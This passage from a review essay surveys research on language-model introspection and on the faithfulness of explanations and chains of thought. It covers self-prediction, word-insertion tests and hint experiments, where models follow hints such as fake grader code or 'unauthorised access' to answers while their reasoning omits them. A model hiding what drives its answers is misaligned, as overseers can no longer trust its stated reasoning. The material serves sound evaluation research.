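Self-prediction had no advantage on any of the four sets. Once the researchers allowed for similarity between models, the models' answers predicted the probabilities of unrelated models slightly better than their own. This is the more damaging result, because it can't be explained by sentence probability being a poor measure of grammar.

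Song and colleagues acknowledge that their null result in open models without special training may not extend to the strongest closed ones. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), which Mahowald co-wrote, describes the earlier finding as one about "some (smaller) models". But size alone doesn't seem to explain the null result, since a separate analysis of the largest open models also found no introspection.

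### Models trained to predict themselves

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), which asked models to predict, without a chain of thought, how they would behave in hypothetical situations. For example, a model might be asked for the second character of the answer it would give if asked to continue a list of animals. The researchers then gave the model the list and compared its answer with its prediction.

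Before fine-tuning, the models did little or no better than always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and fine-tuned other models on the same examples. On new types of task, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama. General ability can't explain the difference, since each model predicted itself better than the other model did. A lack of data doesn't explain GPT-4o's lower accuracy at predicting Llama either, because that accuracy levelled off after about 10,000 examples.

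The trained models could also predict, to some extent, how their own outputs were distributed. If a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict "a" as the second character 70% of the time and "e" 30%. For Llama on the animal lists, training reduced the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies from 23.0 to 8.7, while training another model to predict Llama's behaviour reduced it only to 21.3. The training examples had contained only each model's most likely answer, not the probabilities of the alternatives. Llama improved less on other questions.

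Song and colleagues object that the comparison didn't control for similarity. GPT-4o and Llama differ in their data, design and training, so Llama may predict its own behaviour better than GPT-4o does for the same reason that a close relative of Llama would. A stricter test would fine-tune two seed variants of the same model on one variant's behaviour and compare how well each predicts that behaviour.

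One of Binder and colleagues' own experiments partly answers this. They took a GPT-4o that they had already trained to predict itself and changed its behaviour by training it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without telling it how its behaviour had changed. On questions where the old and new versions behaved differently, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. The two versions are very similar, so general resemblance is a less convincing explanation here.

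The model may not need to observe its own states to produce these results. Binder and colleagues suggest that it runs through the imagined task internally, arrives at an answer such as "Fuji", and then reports the second letter. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that this would give the model access that outsiders lack, but argue that introspection in the strong sense also requires it to represent its own states as such. The distinction hardly matters for predicting behaviour, but it matters a lot for explaining it, since a model could work out that it would write "Fuji" without any information about why.

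The ability was also narrow. The trained models failed to predict features of longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. Llama had no advantage over GPT-4o, which was trained on Llama's behaviour, in predicting whether Llama would abandon an answer when a user challenged it. Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

### Reports and output distributions in later tests

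Researchers can also compare a model's reports with its output distribution by asking about its temperature setting. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) had models judge whether they were running at a high or low temperature. The models were no better at judging their own temperature than that of other models. The researchers propose that a report should count as introspection only if it is more reliable than any judgment an outsider could make with the same amount of computation.

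In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in one case. They gave models ethical dilemmas with two options and estimated each model's choice probabilities by letting it reason through each dilemma ten times. They then had the model predict, without reasoning, which option it would choose after reasoning. GPT-5.2's predictions came much closer to these probabilities than its immediate answers to the dilemmas did. Across several tasks, models without special training also predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, a difference that chance would produce about 2 times in 100.

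This is evidence against a general failure of self-prediction, but the comparison didn't control for how closely each rival resembled the model it was predicting, so the objection about similarity applies again. Another possible explanation for the dilemma result is that the model gave a better-considered answer, which happened to resemble the answer it would reach by reasoning. When the researchers looked inside an open model, they found that a request for a prediction made it spread its attention more widely over the text, and they conjecture that this leads to a more careful analysis of the dilemma.

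Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found almost no self-knowledge in 12 models and model settings, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. They compared the models' predictions about themselves with measured rates of behaviour, such as how often a model gave up a correct answer under pressure in each subject of MMLU. The correlation was 0.04 when the models had only a description of the situation, and 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. It was 0.28 when the models were asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves. Other models' answers about themselves also predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did, with a correlation of 0.35.

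Better predictions therefore came from more information about the situation and a general idea of how AI assistants behave. Asking about "you" mostly made the answers more flattering. Fine-tuning a model on a record of its own behaviour improved some narrow predictions, but it also changed that behaviour, so the model was partly describing how it had behaved before.

Two other papers disagree about whether models explain themselves better than other models explain them. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) reports no consistent advantage for self-explanation after fine-tuning, and a stronger Qwen model could explain Llama's behaviour better than Llama could. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that, in all five model families tested, a model's own explanations helped predict its behaviour more than other models' explanations did.

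Such a test can also compare a language model with a simpler kind of predictor. Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which Llama models learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. On one version of the task, a simple classifier that saw only the input did at least as well as the models. In another version, the researchers first shuffled the labels used to define the activation measure, so that the meaning of the sentences no longer revealed the answer. The models' accuracy then fell close to that of always choosing the more common label, which suggests that their earlier success didn't show they could read their activations.

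### What a sentence's probability measures

Researchers who compare a model's answers with its probabilities often treat the probabilities as the model's real knowledge and the answers as a more or less faithful report of it. Hu and Levy suggested something like this, using the traditional linguistic distinction between competence (what speakers know about their language) and performance (how they use it on a given occasion). They suggested that a model's sentence probabilities correspond to competence and its answers to performance.

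But a sentence's probability depends on much more than grammar. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, treat it as the combined result of what people are likely to say and whether they say it correctly:

P(sentence) = sum over messages and over correct or faulty wording of P(sentence | message, wording) × P(wording | message) × P(message)

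GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge". The first is ungrammatical, but the second is improbable because people on Earth rarely have reason to talk about several moons. A minimal pair avoids this problem if both sentences would express the same message, because the message's probability then affects both equally and the difference mainly reflects the error. Comparing probabilities directly therefore makes sense for "has studied" and "have studied", but not for two sentences about different things.

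Hu and colleagues compared the probabilities that GPT-2 and Llama 3 70B assign to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80% of minimal pairs. But when the researchers pooled the sentences, a random grammatical sentence scored higher than a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, even after they adjusted for length and word frequency. So no single probability threshold can reliably separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

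Models can also contain information about grammar that their sentence probabilities don't reflect. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to distinguish 50,000 ordinary sentences from copies damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. The probe used the activations of open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. On human-written English grammar tests, it did better than the models' probabilities. It did worse at recognising which of two grammatical sentences was more plausible, so it wasn't just a better measure of how likely a sentence is. Its scores were only weakly to moderately correlated with the probabilities, and adding the probabilities to the probe didn't consistently improve it. As with any probe, though, the models may not use this information when they write.

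Asking a model for its judgment is sometimes more accurate than measuring its token probabilities. In Song and colleagues' grammar experiment, asking was more accurate for models with at least 70 billion parameters, while measuring was more accurate for smaller ones. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that asking was generally more accurate for inferences such as the one from "some" to "not all", though no wording of the question was consistently best.

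The larger models' answers reveal knowledge that their sentence probabilities miss, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that probabilities represent competence and answers only performance. These models may have learned grammar explicitly, from textbooks and discussions of usage, as well as by predicting ordinary text full of mistakes. Sentence probabilities are the right measure for predicting whether a model will write "every child have", but anyone who wants it to correct an essay should test its answers. A model that answers questions about English more accurately doesn't necessarily report more accurately on itself. When Song and colleagues tested only the largest models on word prediction, where the probabilities themselves were at issue, a model's answers still matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

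## Whether explanations name the words that change a prediction

Nobody has a list of a model's true reasons to compare with its explanation of an answer, but researchers can create one known reason by changing the question. If inserting a single word changes the answer, a good explanation of the new answer should mention that word.

Pepa Atanasova and colleagues turned this idea into the counterfactual test in 2023. The tester asks the model a question, inserts a word and asks again in a fresh conversation. If the answer changes, the tester counts the new explanation as unfaithful if it doesn't contain the word. The score is the share of answer-changing words that the explanations leave out.

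*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model. The model read a description of an older man sweeping the ground while another person entered a building. It had to say whether the description entailed the statement "An older man is outdoors" (entailment), contradicted it (contradiction) or did neither (neutral). It gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8% and explained that the man could be sweeping inside a building. When the researchers changed "the building" to "the greyish building", the model gave "entailment" a probability of 93.8% and explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. The man was sweeping in both versions, so the sweeping can't account for the change, and the explanation doesn't mention "greyish". Few people would have guessed that the building's colour mattered, so the tester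 has to measure a word's influence rather than guess it.

Siegel and colleagues (2024) raised two objections to the test. First, a model can get a perfect score by repeating the whole question as its explanation, which always includes the inserted word but doesn't show which words mattered. Second, the test counts a word as influential only if it changes the model's answer. With two possible answers, a word that raises the probability of one from 49% to 51% counts, but a word that raises it from 1% to 49% doesn't, although its effect is 24 times as large.

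### Measuring the size of the shift

To deal with the second objection, Siegel and colleagues measured how far each inserted word moved the model's probabilities. They used the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes:

TVD(P, Q) = ½ × sum over labels of |P(label) - Q(label)|

P and Q are the probabilities before and after the insertion. The result runs from 0, if nothing changes, to 1, if all the probability moves to labels that had none before. The formula halves the sum because any probability that one label loses goes to another, so the sum counts it twice.

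Suppose a model gives entailment, neutral and contradiction probabilities of 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10 before the insertion, and 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80 after it. The changes are 0.05, 0.65 and 0.70, which add up to 1.40, and the distance is half of that, 0.70. This means 70 percentage points of probability moved to "contradiction", 65 from "neutral" and 5 from "entailment".

Llama 2 70B produced similar numbers in a real test. It was given a text about three people riding a carriage pulled by four horses and had to judge the statement "The horses are scrawny." Describing the horses as "joyous" raised the probability of "contradiction" from 23.6% to 94.4%, a total shift of 0.70. The model's explanation mentioned the word, saying that the horses were joyous and therefore not scrawny. In another item, calling a father and son "corrupt" moved the probabilities by only 0.07, and the explanation left the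 word out. Both explanations were appropriate, since the first word had a large effect on the prediction and the second had a small one.

Changes between tiny probabilities add little to the distance. A label that goes from 0.0001 to 0.001 becomes ten times as likely but adds almost nothing to the total. This makes sense because the model will hardly ever choose that label either way.

To deal with the first objection, Siegel and colleagues also looked at words that had little effect. Their correlational counterfactual test is the correlation, over many insertions, between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentions the word (1 if it does, 0 if it doesn't). Because a mention is a yes-or-no matter, the correlation has a simple form:

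CCT = (mean shift if mentioned - mean shift if not mentioned) / (standard deviation of the shifts) × √(m × (1 - m))

Here m is the share of explanations that mention the inserted word. Suppose explanations mention 20% of the inserted words, the mean shift is 0.30 for those words and 0.05 for the rest, and the shifts have a standard deviation of 0.20. The correlation is then 0.25 / 0.20 × 0.4 = 0.50. A model that copies out every question gets no credit, because it mentions every inserted word and its mentions therefore can't correlate with the shifts.

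### Long explanations and the Llama 2 results

Siegel and colleagues compared the two tests on three sizes of Llama 2, without instruction tuning, and showed each model 20 examples with explanations written by people. They inserted random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs, and had another model discard the 80% that sounded least natural. They used three datasets: e-SNLI, which contains items like the one about the horses; ECQA, a set of common-sense questions with five options; and ComVE, in which the model has to find the one of two sentences that violates common sense. Llama 2 is long out of date, so the results are now of interest mainly for the contrast between the tests. These are the scores of the 70B model when it answered first and explained afterwards:

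| Dataset | Unfaithful, counterfactual test | Correlational test |
|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

ECQA goes from best to worst. Its human-written explanations are long because they justify the right option and refute the others. The model's explanations were also long and repeated much of the question, so they mentioned most inserted words, whether or not the words had any effect. A word's appearance in an ECQA explanation was therefore very weak evidence that it had mattered.

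A made-up case shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 100 of 1,000 inserted words change the model's answer. A wordy model mentions 80 of these 100 words and 630 of the other 900, while a terse model mentions 50 and 90. On the old test, the wordy model is 20% unfaithful and the terse one 50%. But 36% of the words the terse model mentions changed the answer, compared with 11% for the wordy model and 10% of all inserted words. The correlation between changing the answer and being mentioned is 0.35 for the terse model and 0.07 for the wordy one.

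### How much the probabilities add

This example used only yes-or-no data on whether the answer changed and whether the explanation mentioned the word. In their 2025 follow-up, Siegel and colleagues tested whether such data are enough. They ran a version of the correlational test that doesn't use token probabilities, called the phi-CCT, on 75 models with 500 million to 72 billion parameters. They tried 20,000 insertions per dataset and gave the instruction-tuned models various instructions about explanation length. Across all these settings, the phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variance in the original correlational scores, compared with 9% for the 2023 counterfactual test.

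So nearly all of the improvement came from counting mentions of words that had no effect. The probabilities emphasized in the 2024 paper *The Probabilities Also Matter* made little difference to a model's overall score. One likely reason is that most random words hardly change the probabilities, while a word that changes them a lot usually changes the answer too. Intermediate shifts are even rarer when the model explains before answering, because the explanation has largely determined the answer by then. A few misclassified shifts from 49% to 51% also barely affect a score based on thousands of insertions.

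Probabilities are more useful when a tester has only a few examples, or cares about one influence that may not change the answer, like the applicant's name in the earlier loan example.

A test that doesn't use probabilities also needs stable answers. Siegel and colleagues used greedy decoding, so any change in the answer came from the inserted word. With random sampling, an answer can also change by chance, so the tester has to ask each version of the question many times and compare how often each answer comes up, which amounts to estimating the probabilities.

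### Rare effects and requested length

The correlation also has a weakness, because it depends on how many of the inserted words have an effect. The terse model above mentions 50% of the influential words and 10% of the others. These rates would give a correlation of 0.44 if half of all inserted words changed its answer, 0.35 if one in ten did, and 0.15 if 1.4% did. Insertions changed Qwen 2.5 72B's answers on ComVE 1.4% of the time. A low score may therefore mean only that the random words rarely changed the answer.

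This makes it risky to compare scores across datasets, including those in the Llama 2 table. The conclusion about ECQA still seems sound, because the 2024 paper also plotted how often explanations mentioned words that caused shifts of different sizes. On ECQA the rate stayed roughly flat as the shifts grew, and a shortage of influential words can't explain that.

When influential words are rare, unnecessary mentions lower the correlation more than omissions do, so brief explanations also tend to score better. Qwen 2.5 72B scored better when asked for concise explanations than when asked for comprehensive ones. Comprehensive explanations may still be better for some purposes. Someone checking loan decisions for bias would probably accept many unnecessary mentions rather than miss a mention of the applicant's race.

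Siegel and colleagues therefore proposed a third measure, F-AUROC. They collect explanations under five different instructions about length. For each instruction, they plot the share of influential words mentioned against the share of uninfluential words mentioned. The area under the curve is 0.5 if the explanations always mention both groups at the same rate, and 1 if the explanations under at least one instruction mention every influential word and no uninfluential ones. The measure doesn't depend on how rare influential words are. It also doesn't require token probabilities, so the researchers could also apply it to Claude, GPT and Gemini models.

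Within each family, larger models scored higher on F-AUROC, and all the measures rose with accuracy on the task. This is encouraging, but the tasks were ordinary common-sense questions, where the reason people would find most convincing is often also the one that leads to the right answer. A capable model could mention the right words just by writing the explanation a person would write, without drawing on any record of how it reached its answer. Siegel and colleagues point out that oversight matters most where these reasons differ, for example when a model relies on something it knows people would disapprove of. The scaling trend may not hold in such cases.

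### What a search for the word misses

All these tests check for the inserted word or another form of it, so an explanation that calls the joyous horses "happy" would count as an omission. An explanation that says "the word 'joyous' is irrelevant here" would count as a mention, as would one that contains the word but makes no sense. Siegel and colleagues tried having a language model judge the mentions, but early results suggested that this would introduce different errors. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that mentions can also mislead in tests that use answer hints.

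The tests can't detect redundant reasons. Suppose a description already says that a man is standing in a field, and the tester adds that he is "sunburnt". If the model was already certain that he was outdoors, the new word can't raise that probability much, so the test counts it as having no influence. The model may still have used the word, but an explanation that mentions it gets a lower score.

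### Faithful or only consistent

Even with these problems solved, a high score would not show that an explanation describes the process that produced the answer. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that the existing tests measure self-consistency, meaning agreement among a model's outputs, and that researchers should stop calling it faithfulness. In their view, self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A self-consistent model might use entirely different parameters to produce its answers and its explanations, and a model trained to deceive might keep its outputs consistent while hiding what drives them.

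Siegel and colleagues reply that a word's influence is itself a fact about the model's reasoning. They also point out that looking inside the model doesn't guarantee a sound test, and they expect that reliable measurement may require both measuring words' influence and looking inside the model.

Both sides are partly right, because a failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one. The "greyish" explanation left out a word that changed the answer, and no discovery about the model's internals would alter that. If the model had written that a person who can see a building's colour must be outside, the explanation would have passed. The tester would then know that "greyish" mattered and that the explanation included it, but not whether the model made that inference. The word might have changed the answer through an accidental association in the training data.

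Parcalabescu and Frank note that using probabilities lets the tester compare two outputs without judging whether they mean the same thing. But probabilities are outputs too, and the yes-or-no version gives nearly the same scores, so using probabilities doesn't turn a test of consistency into a test of faithfulness.

Parcalabescu and Frank also ran eight versions of existing tests on 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. The results varied widely by test. On e-SNLI, the share of Llama 2 7B's explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65%. GPT-2 almost always scored close to 0% or 100% on the chain-of-thought tests because it hardly ever changed its answer. It passed when it was supposed to keep its answer, as after a paraphrase, and failed when it was supposed to change it, as after an inserted mistake.

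Some of these tests check whether an explanation names an influence on the answer, and others check whether the answer depends on the chain of thought. A model can do well on one kind and badly on the other, so disagreement between the tests shows that they aren't interchangeable, but it doesn't show that they all fail.

Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, does not require inserting words. It hides random parts of the input to measure how much each input token contributes to the probability of the answer and to the tokens of the explanation. The score, from -1 to 1, is the similarity between these two sets of contributions. A low score means that the model drew on different parts of the question when answering than when explaining. They consider CC-SHAP a step closer to the model's workings, but still call it a measure of self-consistency.

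Some tests also go wrong because the edit is too weak. In one dataset, a chain of thought about wearing sandals in snow includes the step that snow is cold. The edited version says that snow is warm, but the next step still says that the wearer's feet will get cold and wet. A model that keeps its answer after this edit may still be following the chain. Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026), in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, had a Gemini model rate the strength of such edits, after checking that its ratings agreed closely with a person's. In all 16 datasets, more than half of the edits to single steps were too weak to justify a different answer.

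They also tried to measure an edit's strength by the change in the text's average log-probability under GPT-2. This change had a correlation with human ratings of only 0.07 for edited questions and -0.28 for edited chains of thought. An edit can make a sentence much less predictable without affecting the argument, or reverse the argument by adding a single predictable "not". Weak edits are less of a problem for the correlational word test, because it measures each word's effect on the model's own answer and uses the ineffective words for comparison.

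### Scoring the tests against known causes

Zaman and Srivastava's benchmark is a more direct check. They altered models so that the researchers knew which of two explanations was true of each model, then counted how often a test scored the true explanation higher. The counterfactual test scored 0.000 on all four tasks with both models, where guessing would get about 0.5.

The counterfactual test's score of exactly zero reflects the scoring method more than the test itself. Zaman and Srivastava gave credit only when the true explanation scored strictly higher than the other, so ties counted as failures, and a yes-or-no test produces many ties. Their explanations were about facts such as whether Berlin or London is the capital of France. There is no reason for either explanation to mention a random adjective that the test inserts, so both will nearly always get the same verdict. The zero shows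 that the test can't tell such explanations apart, but not that it fails to detect omitted words.

Ties also explain much of the advantage of graded scores, since even random scores would rank the true explanation first half the time. On the fact-checking task with Qwen 2.5 7B, the test that replaces the chain of thought with dots scored 0.008 in its yes-or-no form and 0.824 when the researchers used the change in the answer's prediction score. With Gemma 2 9B, however, the same graded test scored 0.280, far worse than guessing. Truncated or meaningless text may change a model's predictions for reasons unrelated to whether the explanation is true.

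CC-SHAP was just as erratic on a task about analogies between capitals, with 0.345 for Qwen and 0.898 for Gemma when the explanation followed the answer. The benchmark itself may be at fault here, because the supposedly true explanations may not have been true of these models. If an alteration works, the true explanation should be more predictable to the altered model than the false one. This happened less than half the time on the analogies but nearly always on the fact-checking task, so the fact-checking results deserve more trust.

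The benchmark as built can't show how good the correlational test is, because it requires a score for each explanation and a correlation can only be calculated across a set of explanations. Zaman and Srivastava suggest a graded counterfactual test for future work.

### Training on one measure and testing on another

Another way to compare measures is to train a model to do better on one and see whether its scores on the others improve. If all the measures captured the same property, the scores should rise together. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. The work is also a chapter of Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (July 2026).

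In one study, researchers had a model write several chains of thought for each question, scored them on one of several measures, and trained the model either to imitate the best chain or to prefer it to the worst. Four of the measures involved cutting the chain short, inserting a mistake, paraphrasing it or replacing it with dots. Another involved changing the model's parameters to make it "unlearn" the knowledge in one step of the chain, then checking whether its answer changed.

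Training on a measure that tampers with the text improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases (83%). Training on unlearning improved the text-based scores in 47 of 55 cases (85%), leaving out one training run. These shares are almost the same, although Sun and colleagues conclude that unlearning is the more reliable target. The size of the gains varied more. On a set of logic questions, training on the dots measure improved the unlearning score 79% as much as training on unlearning directly, while training on chains cut short improved it only 23% as much.

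Transfer among the four text-based measures was weaker. Training on one measure improved the score on another in 96 of 144 cases (67%), compared with about half if the measures were unrelated. Training on inserted mistakes made the paraphrasing score worse in 8 of 12 cases. This makes sense because a model does well on inserted mistakes if its answer changes easily, and on paraphrasing if its answer stays the same. Ideally, the model would respond only to changes in meaning, but training on one of the two measures doesn't teach it to distinguish them from changes in wording.

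Even when scores rise together, greater faithfulness may not be the cause. On one of the two datasets, the training also raised the models' accuracy by 6 to 8 percentage points on average, and whatever made them more accurate may also have raised several scores. Sun and colleagues don't claim to have validated any of the measures, since nobody knows the models' true reasoning.

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) first used the word-insertion test to train Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B to say whether an inserted word had changed their answer. The correlation between Llama's replies and the truth rose from about zero to 0.537. Yet when the researchers asked these models to explain their answers, the explanations still failed to mention the words the models had learned to identify.

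Cheah and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for mentioning words that had changed the answer and leaving out words that hadn't. This worked better, and the correlation between influence and mention reached 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. These correlations aren't directly comparable with the lower ones for Llama 2, because the researchers made sure that half of the inserted words were influential, and as shown above, a model with the same habits scores much higher on such a balanced set. They also identified the influential words before training and didn't measure how much training then changed the models' answers, so the models may partly have learned to name words that no longer influenced them.

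What the models learned carried over to new datasets with the same kind of insertion, but much less to statements such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". The Llama model trained on single words reached a correlation of 0.178 on those statements, and Qwen showed no comparable effect.

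## Hints that change an answer but go unmentioned in the reasoning

A random adjective rarely changes a model's answer, and when it does, the tester can't predict the new answer. A statement such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C" is easier to study because it pushes the model towards a known option. Researchers have mostly used such hints to test chains of thought, not explanations written after the answer.

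The tester first asks a multiple-choice question without the hint. If the model answers A, for example, the tester asks again in a fresh conversation and adds the professor's opinion that the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the tester checks whether its reasoning credits the hint. Cases where the model keeps its answer or switches to B or D don't count. If the model switches to the hinted option in 200 of 1,000 trials and its reasoning credits the hint in 50 of those 200, the mention rate is 25%. This rate doesn't measure how often a model follows hints, so a model that follows 1% of them can have the same mention rate as one that follows half.

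The test goes back to Miles Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes one version, in which the correct option was always in the same position in the prompt's examples. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option in that position for the new question. Their reasoning never mentioned the pattern, and when the pattern led them to a wrong answer, their reasoning justified that answer in detail. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks.

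The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* treats this experiment as a test of a simple picture, in which the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning alone produces the answer. If the answer changes while the reasoning stays roughly the same, the picture must be wrong. But if the models argued for a different option, their reasoning did change, and the position may have affected the answer by changing the argument. The experiment shows that the written reasoning left out an influence, but not how that influence affected the answer.

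### Mention rates in reasoning models

Yanda Chen and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 on two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, with six kinds of hint. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic's summary of their paper, reports that when Claude used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, compared with 39% for R1. For a more worrying group of hints, which included a claim that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The chains that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

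Chen and colleagues also trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard maths and coding problems, rewarding only correct results. They expected the model to rely more on its reasoning and therefore to mention more of what influenced it. The mention rate rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, they rewarded wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The model learned to follow the hints more than 99% of the time, but in most test environments it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

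Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, found much higher mention rates in 12 open-weight reasoning models. The hints always pointed to a wrong option, and five kinds of written hint changed the models' answers 10,276 times. Young measured the mention rate in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the second, a chain of thought counted as mentioning the hint if it contained certain keywords, such as a reference to the professor's opinion, and a panel of three models judged the rest.

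| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You" chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata containing an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access revealed this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods differ most on the professor hint, probably because a keyword search counts a mention even when the model sets the professor's opinion aside and reaches C by its own argument. Rates also varied widely between models, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed 1.6 Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4. A model's size barely predicted its rate.

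Young's rate for DeepSeek R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues had reported. Young suggests that the new hints may have been more explicit, the hosted version of R1 may have changed, or the new judge may have counted a wider range of statements as mentions. Another replication in 2026, on ten Claude models and twenty others, used hints much closer to the originals but also failed to reproduce the R1 figures. R1 followed wrong hints far less often than in the original study and credited them in its reasoning far more often. Results were similar on two hosting services.

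The choice of judge seems to explain part of the difference. When Claude 3 Opus judged R1's transcripts, the mention rate was close to the original figure, but Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same transcripts to be much more faithful. In one transcript, R1 was asked about an 87-year-old patient who refuses insulin. The prompt contained supposed grading code that accepted only B, seeking a court-appointed guardian. R1 argued at length for C, respecting her refusal, but noted several times that the code required B, and then answered B. Claude Opus 4.8 counted this as crediting the hint, but Claude 3 Opus didn't, because R1 had argued against relying on the code. Without agreed labels for such cases, we can't tell which mention rate is right.

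The replication also found that newer Claude models still follow hints, although Anthropic had written that they no longer did so often enough for the test to be useful. All 30 models credited wrong hints more often than correct ones. Part of this gap is an artefact, because a model that got a question wrong once may get it right on a second attempt without help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so about 15% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 about 31%. If a correct hint is present on the second attempt, the test wrongly counts the model as having followed the hint without mentioning it. After the researchers removed questions that a model sometimes answered correctly by itself, the median gap across models was still 19 percentage points. *CRoS* (2026) avoids the problem by using only wrong hints, on open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without them.

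The result also depends on which text the reader can see. Using keywords alone, Young found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets this gap as the models suppressing what they have recognised, but a final answer is usually a short justification that leaves out most of the reasoning. In the other replication, the newest GPT-5.6 models were among those that followed wrong hints most often, and they rarely mentioned the hints. However, the researchers could see only summaries of these models' reasoning.

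### Omission and incompleteness

Zaman and Srivastava replied to the hint experiments in December 2025 with *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. They argue that reasoning labeled unfaithful by the test may only be incomplete. Many components of a model work in parallel, so any short account of its computation must leave things out. A chain of thought could omit the hint and still report other factors that affected the answer.

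They first reproduced the usual result. On three small models, three sets of questions and three kinds of hint, the standard test flagged at least 80% of the switches as unfaithful. The hints were the professor's opinion, metadata containing the answer, and black squares that marked the correct options in the examples and the suggested option in the question. The test flagged nearly every switch for the metadata and the squares. With two larger models, the lowest rate in any setting was 65%.

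In one follow-up test of the flagged chains, replacing the whole chain with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for Llama 3.2 3B with the black squares. The answer therefore often depended on the reasoning, even though the reasoning did not mention the hint.

Their next test comes closer to the question of completeness. If a model leaves out the hint only because a short text can't include everything, some of its other attempts should include it. Zaman and Srivastava generated 128 responses per question and looked at those that switched to the hinted answer. From these they estimated the chance that at least one of k responses would mention the hint:

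chance = 1 - C(n - c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of responses that switched, c is the number of those that mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 16 responses, Google's Gemma 3 4B mentioned the professor at least once in about 90% of cases. The other two small models stayed below 50%. For the metadata and black-square hints, extra responses made little difference for any of the three models.

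The 90% is less reassuring than it sounds. If all 128 responses to a question switch and only 16 of them (12.5%) mention the professor, a random sample of 16 responses already has a 90% chance of including at least one mention. A user, who reads only one response, would still see no mention of the hint seven times out of eight.

The formula produces a steady rise with k whenever the mention rate is above zero, though Zaman and Srivastava consider this rise evidence of incompleteness. Different mention rates are also enough to explain why the curves differ between hints, though they argue that the curves should rise in similar ways if mentions were a matter of luck. If a model mentions the metadata once in 1,000 responses, the chance of at least one mention in 16 responses is only 1.6%, which would look flat on a graph. The experiment shows that Gemma can mention the professor but usually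 doesn't, though it doesn't show why.

Their judge was also unreliable. According to human labels, only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Repeated sampling makes false alarms a bigger problem, because a judge that wrongly reports a mention in 5% of responses would report at least one in 16 responses 56% of the time, even if the model never mentioned the hint. The flat curves for the other hints suggest that false alarms weren't this common for every hint, but a judge might make more of them on some kinds of hint than on others.

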